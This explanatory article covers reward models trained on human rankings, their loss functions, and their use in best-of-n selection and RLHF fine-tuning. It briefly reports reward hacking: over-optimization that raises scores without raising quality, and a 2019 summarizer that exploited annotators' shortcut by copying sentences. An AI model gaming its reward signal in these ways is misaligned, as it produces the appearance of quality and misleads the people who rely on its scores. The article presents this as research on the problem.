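# Reward models trained on human rankings, and their use to select the best of n generated answers

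## How a reward model is used to pick one answer from many

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. It learns from human judgements about which of several answers is better. The score has two main uses. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement fine-tuning, developers use the scores to train the language model itself. The second use is better known because it is the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT.

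The approach was used for video games and simulated robots before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward model to the choices. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied the approach to text, training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles.

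### One prompt, many answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt run twice therefore usually gives two different answers, and one may be clearly better than the other. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, with lower values favouring the most likely tokens.

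The model that writes the candidate answers is called the base model, although it has often already had some training on human-written demonstrations. Selection depends entirely on these answers being different from one another, because a reward model has very little to choose between when they are nearly identical. Variety is not guaranteed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, drew 50 responses per query from each model it examined and describes them as often similar or repetitive.

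### Why people compare instead of grading

Annotators can judge answers by scoring each one, for example out of ten, or by comparing them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Scores are inconsistent partly because people use scales differently. One annotator might give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3, so an average score reflects the annotators' generosity as well as the answer's quality. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a scale.

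Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods on seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers on each. Some workers gave numerical scores, which the researchers then turned into orderings, and the others compared pairs directly. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring. The gap was smallest for rating advertising taglines, at 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring. But this was the task most like judging a chatbot's answers, since it has no right answer and "error" means disagreement between people.

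Later studies also favour comparison, by margins that depend on the material:

- Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.
- *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) covers the emotional tone of words and phrases. Picking the best and worst item from a set of four matched the reliability of a rating scale with 30% of the annotations.
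- Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, worked with professional translators. Plain side-by-side ranking barely beat marking errors in one translation at a time: 0.238 against 0.218 for Chinese to English, and 0.240 against 0.235 for English to German, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The case for comparing answers rather than rating them is good but, for text, not overwhelming. A comparison carries at most one bit of information and does not record how much better the winner was. Ratings and comparisons also measure slightly different things. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers separately and found that they disagreed for 58% of pairs judged by humans. That figure includes pairs where both answers got the same rating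 but one was preferred in the comparison. Still, some of the disagreement is real. Annotators tended to rate denser answers higher, but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

Human comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Any method that turns these comparisons into scores has to allow for disagreement between people.

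### From comparisons to a single number

A reward model is usually built from a language model. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Engineers replace that layer with one that turns the same vector into a single number. The new layer is very small. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the vector has 4,096 entries (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the new layer is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers. Engineers then train the new layer together with the rest of the network, which retains what it has learned about language.

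To train it, one needs a rule that connects scores to human choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead increases. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, converting the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

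Suppose the base model writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0. The first answer leads the second by 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would prefer the first. The same formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the first would be preferred to the third, and 0.90 that it would be preferred to the fourth. The probability is 0.67 for the second over the third and for the third over the fourth, because both gaps are 0.7.

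Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. If the model gave the first answer a 69% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.37 when the annotator prefers it and 1.17 when the annotator prefers the second. In the latter case, the correction to the two scores is more than twice as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best fit all the choices, including those that contradict each other. The losses for rankings of more than two answers build on the same formula.

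The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all four leaves every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their scores so that the base model's answers averaged 0 with a variance of 1. On that scale, an answer that scores 1.2 is well above the base model's average but isn't necessarily correct. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every answer in a comparison may be wrong, and the annotator still picks the least bad. Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt, so the data don't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. These limits don't affect the choice among four answers to one question, but they matter a good deal to anyone who wants to read a low score as a warning.

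The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation that reduces everything people care about in an answer to one number. Under the model, the chance of human error also approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, since people misclick and lose attention even when the choice is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which would lower the 0.90 in the example to 0.86.

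### Best-of-n selection

With a trained reward model in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Give each answer, together with the prompt, to the reward model and record its score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

In the example, n is 4 and the user sees the first answer. Best-of-n selection doesn't require changing the base model or having access to its weights. Wu (2025) therefore classes it as "training-free" in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward-based methods, and recommends such methods where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. Many papers call best-of-n selection "rejection sampling", but Lambert keeps that term for a different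 procedure, in which developers then train the model on the winning answers.

The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate how much the user gains from selection. In the example, the winner should beat an answer picked at random from the same four with probability 0.73, if a tie with itself counts as half a win. But this estimate relies on the reward model's own scores. If the first answer's score is wrong, selection still returns that answer every time.

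Only new human judgements can show whether selection has improved the answers, and the result depends on how the evaluators are asked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo to save money, and used each for best-of-n selection. When human evaluators compared the selected answers with reference answers, the comparison-trained model improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When the evaluators gave ratings instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. The comparison-trained model had a large advantage only when the evaluators also made comparisons.

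### Reinforcement fine-tuning with the same scorer

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the same scores to change the language model's weights. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most of the early experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million answers.

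The quantity to maximize is not the score alone. Write ρ for the base model and π for the model in training. The objective is

$$\text{average score of answers from } \pi \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution over answers has moved from another. To compute it, draw an answer from the new model, ask how many times more probable that answer is under the new model than under the base model, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the new model often writes things that the base model would almost never write. The number β sets the price of each nat.

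Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the answers. It also keeps the model's text close to the base model's, which is the text the annotators compared, because scores for very different text are unreliable. In their story task, annotators judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

As a simple example of the trade-off, suppose the base model can write only these four answers, each with probability one quarter, and β is 1.

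| Model | Probabilities of the four answers | Average score | KL (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Best trade-off | 0.56, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Always the first answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.20 | 1.39 | −0.19 |

Always giving the top answer earns the highest score, but it strays so far from the base model that the result is worse than not training at all. The middle row follows from Lambert's derivation that the best possible model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller β shifts more probability to high-scoring answers. The first answer gets 79% of the probability at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, because no one can list every answer a language model might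 write.

### What each method changes, and what it costs

Best-of-n selection does not change the base model and requires running the reward model for every question, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning produces a new model that can answer questions without the reward model.

Best-of-4 requires writing and scoring four answers for every request, although the operator can change n from one request to the next. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and almost no extra compute afterwards. As a rough comparison, best-of-4 writes three surplus answers per request, so after about 670,000 requests it has written as many surplus answers as the two million in the 2019 training runs. The break-even point in compute comes later, because a training step takes more compute than writing an answer.

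With selection, the user gets an answer that the base model could have given unaided on a lucky draw, and that the reward model scored above the other samples. With fine-tuning, the user gets a single draw from a changed model, and that answer is not scored before it is sent. In the four-answer world, best-of-4 returns the worst answer only if all four draws produce it, which happens 1 time in 256. The fine-tuned model in the middle row of the table still gives that answer about 1 time in 16. However, fine-tuning can make common an answer that the base model would write once in a million tries, which is too rare for selection to find with any practical n. A developer can also do both by selecting among samples from a fine-tuned model. Both methods optimize against the same imperfect reward model, and doing this too much leads to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising but the true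 quality does not.

### Two meanings of "ranking best-of-n outputs"

The phrase can describe two different jobs for an annotator. In one, the base model writes n new answers and the annotator ranks them or picks the best. No reward model has scored or filtered these answers, and the judgements are typically used to train the first one. Ziegler and colleagues began this way, with four samples per prompt, partly because reading a long prompt once and judging four answers takes less work than rereading it for every pair.

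In the other sense, a reward model already exists and selects an answer before the annotator sees anything. Of the four answers in the example, the annotator would see only the one that scored 1.2 and would compare it with something else, perhaps the top-scoring answer from another batch. OpenAI's next project, on summarization, sent annotators outputs selected in this way.

Fresh samples range from good to bad in the proportions the base model produces. Selected outputs come from the top of the reward model's score range, where mistakes do the most damage because users would see these answers. When two selected outputs have nearly equal scores, the reward model is least able to predict which one an annotator will prefer. The Bradley–Terry probability is close to 0.5, so the annotator's choice adds information that the scores lacked.

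The 2019 experiments offer indirect evidence that the second kind of data can be worth collecting. Ziegler and colleagues collected new judgements on a model's outputs as they fine-tuned it, and refitted the reward model to them. This is similar to sending best-of-n winners back to annotators, which they did not do. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on samples from the original model. On the simpler story tasks, the new judgements made no clear difference.

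## Turning human rankings into a scorer: InstructGPT

The Bradley–Terry formula describes a choice between two answers, but annotators often see more than two at a time. Developers have to decide how many answers to show, whether to ask for a winner or a complete ranking, and how to turn the annotations into a loss. OpenAI asked for a winner in 2019 and for a complete ranking in 2022, when it built the reward model for InstructGPT. Work from 2026 examines which comparisons are worth collecting.

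### Picking the best of four

In the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators a prompt with four answers and asked only which was best. This reduces the reading needed for each comparison. Suppose the prompt is a 1,000-word article and each answer is a 100-word summary. An annotator who compares two summaries reads 1,200 words and produces one comparison. An annotator who picks the best of four reads 1,400 words and produces three comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others, so each comparison requires about 467 words of reading.

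The loss uses the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. If r(i) is the score of answer i, the probability that the annotator picks answer b is

$$P(b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(b)}}{e^{r(1)} + e^{r(2)} + e^{r(3)} + e^{r(4)}}$$

and the loss is again the negative natural logarithm. With two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. For the four answers with scores 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0, the exponentials are 3.32, 1.49, 0.74 and 0.37, which add up to 5.92. The first answer's chance of being picked is therefore 3.32/5.92, or 0.561.

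To test whether such choices carry enough information, Ziegler and colleagues first replaced the human with a program that always picked the answer a sentiment classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, fine-tuning raised the classifier's score almost as much as it did with direct access to the classifier, though real annotators are less consistent than a program.

Simple tasks needed few human choices. Annotators preferred story continuations from a model fine-tuned with 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

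The summarization experiment used 60,000 choices and went less well. The fine-tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators quickly checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. A better loss function can't fix this problem, because a reward model learns whatever predicts the annotators' choices, including their shortcuts.

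### From a winner to a full ranking

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank all the answers to a prompt instead of naming only the best, which would lose the order of the others. Their project produced InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI fine-tuned from its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and showed them 4 to 9 answers to each prompt. The contractors first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. They then sorted the answers from best to worst, and the interface encouraged them to tie answers that seemed equally good.

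A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Half of the prompts were 64 tokens or shorter, so ranking several answers together saved only a modest amount of prompt reading. The main gain was that each answer was used in several comparisons. Nine answers split into separate pairs would give only four comparisons.

The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers are not independent judgements, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them gives at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could give. Ranking four answers gives at most 4.6 bits, and picking only the best of four gives at most 2.

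Ranking answers also takes more effort than picking the best one. Finding the best of four by comparing two at a time takes three comparisons. Sorting all four can take five, and sorting nine can take 19, even with the most efficient method. A full ranking of four answers therefore gives only six pairs for up to five comparisons, while a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs for up to 19.

The right K also depends on how many different prompts a developer wants to cover. Suppose annotators have time to read 36 answers:

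| Arrangement | Prompts covered | Pairs | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 answers per prompt | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 answers per prompt, ranked | 9 | 54 | 41 |
| 9 answers per prompt, ranked | 4 | 144 | 74 |

Longer rankings give more pairs per prompt, but labelers can cover fewer prompts in the same time. Covering more prompts may be more useful than collecting more pairs if the reward model will have to score answers to many kinds of request.

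InstructGPT's training set had rankings for 33,207 prompts. Customers submitted 26,584 of these through OpenAI's API, and contractors wrote the rest. Each prompt had 4 to 9 answers, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties. According to Ouyang and colleagues, most of the answers came from models trained only on human-written demonstrations, and some came from models that had already been trained with PPO.

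OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but changed the instructions for the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the result.

### Why pairs from the same prompt stay together

When Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It fitted the training pairs but predicted new ones badly.

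The cause was repetition, since each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the training run, so the same answer contributes to as many as eight separate updates of the network's weights. This is similar to training on the data eight times, and the InstructGPT reward model was already prone to overfitting after one pass. With enough repetition, a large network can memorize which texts won instead of learning what made them better.

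Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The loss for a prompt with K answers is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. All the pairs now contribute to the same update, so each answer affects the weights only once per pass. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

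The grouping also saves computation, because the network scores each answer only once and subtraction gives the difference for every pair. Nine answers take 9 runs of the network, instead of the 72 needed if the 36 pairs were separate examples with two answers each. Four answers take 4 runs instead of 12.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without the division, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6.

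Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so one pass through the training set took only about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference. But when a second pass was added, the reward model quickly overfitted and its predictions on held-out data got worse.

### The finished reward model

OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to fine-tune language models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a second network that PPO uses to estimate how high an answer will score. Making both networks that large would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In early experiments,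 reward models with 6 billion parameters led to equally good fine-tuned models. Best-of-n selection doesn't use a value function, so part of the argument for a small reward model doesn't apply to it.

Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point of the scores at the average for the contractors' own demonstrations, so a positive score means an answer scored higher than the average human demonstration. In 2019, the zero point was the base model's average.

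The InstructGPT team tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out, where guessing would give 50%. The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the contractors, although all of them had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

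The contractors, choosing between two answers, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The 2019 researchers agreed 60% of the time, but they were choosing among four answers, which makes agreement by chance less likely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the contractors score 0.45 and the researchers 0.47, so the contractors were no more consistent.

The reward model's 72.4% accuracy may have been below the limit set by human disagreement, even though the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Two people who each make occasional mistakes disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the majority. If all the pairs were equally hard and the contractors judged independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each contractor sided with the majority 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would predict 84% of their choices. If instead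 the contractors all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no reward model could do better than 72.6%. The true limit is somewhere between these two figures, so the possible improvement was between almost nothing and 11 percentage points.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT using PPO with this reward model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

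OpenAI also used the reward model to choose between models. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations, its loss on held-out text began to rise after one pass through them, which is normally a sign to stop. But the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, so the team trained for 16 passes and picked the final version by its reward model score. Two of the researchers also competed to write the best introductory prompt for the original GPT-3, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

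### Three losses on the same four answers

A ranking can train a reward model in at least three ways. The 2019 loss uses only the top choice, and InstructGPT's uses all the pairs. A third option, the Plackett–Luce model, assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It assumes the annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on, with a softmax at each step.

Suppose an annotator ranks the four answers in the same order as their scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0. The pairwise losses are:

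| Pair | Score difference | Probability of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |
| First over third | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.201 |
| First over fourth | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Second over third | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.403 |
| Second over fourth | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.220 |
| Third over fourth | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.403 |

The mean is 0.284. If the reward model gave all four answers the same score, it would be 0.693.

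Under Plackett–Luce, the first answer wins among four with probability 0.561, the second wins among the remaining three with probability 0.574, and the third beats the fourth with probability 0.668. Multiplying these gives 0.215 for the whole order. A reward model that scored all four answers equally would give each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 0.042.

To see what information each loss uses, suppose the annotator had put the third answer above the second:

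| Quantity | Ranking matches the scores | Second and third swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Top-choice probability | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Mean pairwise loss | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Plackett–Luce probability of the order | 0.215 | 0.128 |

The top-choice loss doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer won. The other two register the disagreement.

The losses can also move the same answer's score in opposite directions. With the top-choice loss, the gradient corrects the four scores by +0.44, −0.25, −0.13 and −0.06. The second answer's score falls most because it is the highest after the winner's, even though the annotator thought that answer better than the other two. With the mean pairwise loss, the corrections are +0.10, +0.04, −0.03 and −0.10, so the second answer's score rises. The order of the losing answers can matter even though best-of-n selection returns only the top one, because the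 same network also scores answers to other prompts, and whatever made this answer second-best might make another one the winner.

The pairwise loss treats the six comparisons as separate pieces of evidence, although some of them follow from the others. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking of four answers. Plackett–Luce treats the ranking as one event, but it assumes that annotators pick the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on, which doesn't describe someone who starts by throwing out the worst answer.

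Like single comparisons, rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another. InstructGPT's contractors gave ratings from 1 to 7 before they ranked, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. The loss also left out ties, which would have been direct evidence that two answers should get similar scores.

### What a reward model learns from the best of N

Many developers now keep only one pair for each prompt. They sample N answers, find the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Often an AI system judges the answers instead of a human annotator. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that it is only partly true that a larger N helps, even though it produces better winning answers.

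They assume that the answers have a true order and that the judge always identifies the best one. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer from the base model is no better than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N answers is no better than y only if all N are no better than y, which happens with probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that all N are strictly worse leaves the probability that y is the winner:

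$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the base model. In that case, with unlimited data, the scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss are

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c$$

where P_base(y) is the probability that the base model writes y, and c is a constant for the prompt. An answer scores highly if it appears much more often among the winners than among ordinary samples. These scores always put the answers in the correct order.

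The sizes of the scores are another matter. Suppose again that the base model can write only four answers, each with probability one quarter. The formula gives these target scores, with c set to zero:

| N | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Share of comparisons between second and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.02 | −1.45 | −4.16 | 10.4% |
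| 16 | 1.38 | −3.22 | −9.70 | −20.79 | 0.3% |

This calculation depends only on the order of the answers and how often the base model writes them, not on how much better one answer is than another. The best answer scores 0.34 higher than the second at N = 2 and 4.59 higher at N = 16. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps imply that the best answer wins 58% and 99% of the time, but the judge prefers it every time in both cases. Scores trained on data of this kind can rank answers correctly, but they don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

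In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same N samples as the winner, so the winner is always the better of the two. An independent sample would sometimes be better than the best of N, which would keep the gaps between scores finite. Without such cases, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps, and the result depends on what limits the network's scores. For networks with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the corresponding formula as N grows. With a random rejected answer, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N−1). With the worst answer, the result approaches a similar formula, in which the probability of being the worst of N replaces P_base, and the difference shrinks exponentially.

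### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

A reward model trained on limited data makes errors in its scores, but these matter only when they are large enough to reverse the order of two answers. Wider margins between scores make such reversals less likely. A large N helps because the margins in the formula grow roughly in proportion to N.

The last column of the table shows the disadvantage. At N = 16, the best of the four answers is the winner 99% of the time, so nearly every comparison involves it, and only about one in 300 is between the second and third answers. If the rejected answer is the worst instead of a random one, almost all the comparisons are eventually between the best answer and the worst. Pukdee and colleagues call the breadth of the comparisons connectivity, and prove that it can shrink exponentially as N grows, which leaves the reward model with little evidence about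 answers in the middle.

They conclude that developers should choose a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful. They first tested this on artificial data with 16 possible answers and a known scoring function. With few comparisons, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 comparisons it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

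Results with real text support only half of the conclusion. Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests, and generated answers with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N therefore helped when pairs were scarce, but N = 2 never did better than the larger values. The researchers suggest this may be because their test pairs were not spread evenly over all answers, which would make connectivity less important than in the artificial data.

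The N = 16 data has a quarter as many pairs as the N = 2 data, but each pair takes more work to generate and judge. The N = 16 data required 32,768 generated answers, twice the 16,384 required for N = 2. To find the best answer, Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which they say takes log₂ N comparisons, or 4 for N = 16. But 4 is the number of rounds. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so a tournament among 16 takes 15 comparisons, or 30,720 for all 2,048 prompts. That is nearly four times as many as the N = 2 data needed. A large N reduces human effort only if people can pick out the best of many candidates at a glance, which Pukdee and colleagues think is plausible for images. It is much less plausible for sixteen long answers. A developer who ran the tournament could also train on all 15 comparisons per prompt, as OpenAI did with its rankings, instead of keeping one.

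In the UltraFeedback experiment, another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rather than people, provided the labels and decided which answers counted as correct in the test. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently one reward model can copy another that never contradicts itself. Human annotators contradict themselves and each other. Their errors might favour a larger N, because the best answer and a random one usually differ clearly, or a smaller N, because finding the best of sixteen is hard. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

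The choice of base model matters too, because in the formula the margin between two answers grows faster with N when the base model often writes answers that fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 pairs and N = 4 by varying how often answers of different quality appeared among the candidates. On a safety dataset, where the reward model had to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, accuracy improved most when they added low-scoring answers and fell substantially when they added high-scoring ones. Adding high-scoring answers also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. The strongest available model is therefore not always the best source of training comparisons, even if its answers are the ones people will eventually see.

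### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a large pool of unlabelled pairs can also use the current reward model to choose which ones to send to annotators. A reward model only needs to predict which answer in a pair is better, so Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, estimate the score gap for every pair, along with a margin of error. If the margin of error is smaller than the gap, the model can already predict the winner with reasonable confidence. They send annotators the pair for which the margin of error exceeds the gap by the most.

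Suppose there are three candidate pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin of error minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Some existing methods select for the largest margin of error and would choose A, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, selects for the smallest gap and would choose C, although the estimate for C is already precise. Zhao and Jun's method chooses B.

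The savings can be large in theory. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might have a true gap of 1 and the last a gap of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with one over the square of the gap, so the last pair needs roughly 100 times as many as each of the others. A method that uses only the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of 100 × 100 = 10,000 labels to settle the hard pair. Zhao and Jun's method stops labelling the easy pairs once they are settled, so it needs on the order of 100 + 100 = 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

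The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model frozen and trained only the final layer that produces the score, adding labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. One of these, D-optimal design, chooses pairs to reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model. It did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but had nearly caught up with the new method by the end.

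This pattern helps reconcile Zhao and Jun's preference for close pairs with the advantage Pukdee and colleagues found for a large N, which produces pairs with clear winners. With few labels, a reward model's predictions are uncertain for almost all answers, and it learns the broad differences between good and bad answers from clear comparisons. Close comparisons become more useful after that. In both studies, the best pairs to label depend on how much data the developer already has.

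Zhao and Jun also checked whether better training pairs lead to better best-of-n selection. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had each trained reward model pick one. Two larger reward models then scored the chosen answers. At all three labelling budgets, both gave higher average scores to the answers picked by reward models trained with the new method than to those picked using any of the five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. No human judged the selected answers, so the test shows better agreement with two other reward models, which may make some of the same mistakes.

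## Sending selected outputs back to annotators: OpenAI's summarization project

In 2020 OpenAI ran a loop in which a reward model picked the best of n summaries, annotators compared these with other summaries, and the annotators' choices helped train the next reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained four generations of reward models this way and released 64,832 comparisons. They also used a simple formula for how far best-of-n selection moves the output from what the base model would write unaided. Later papers adopted the formula, which turns out to give an upper limit rather than an exact value.

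The texts came from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary. After filtering, the collection had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The poster's own summary, 24 to 48 tokens long, served as the reference for each post. The researchers chose Reddit posts over news articles because copying works too well on news, where annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Sentences copied from Reddit posts make poor summaries, so a model can't succeed by copying, the shortcut that spoiled the 2019 experiment.

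### Annotators who agreed with the researchers

In 2019, annotators often approved of summaries that the researchers thought were mediocre. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and gave them regular feedback on their work. An annotator first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The annotator then compared the two summaries and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better.

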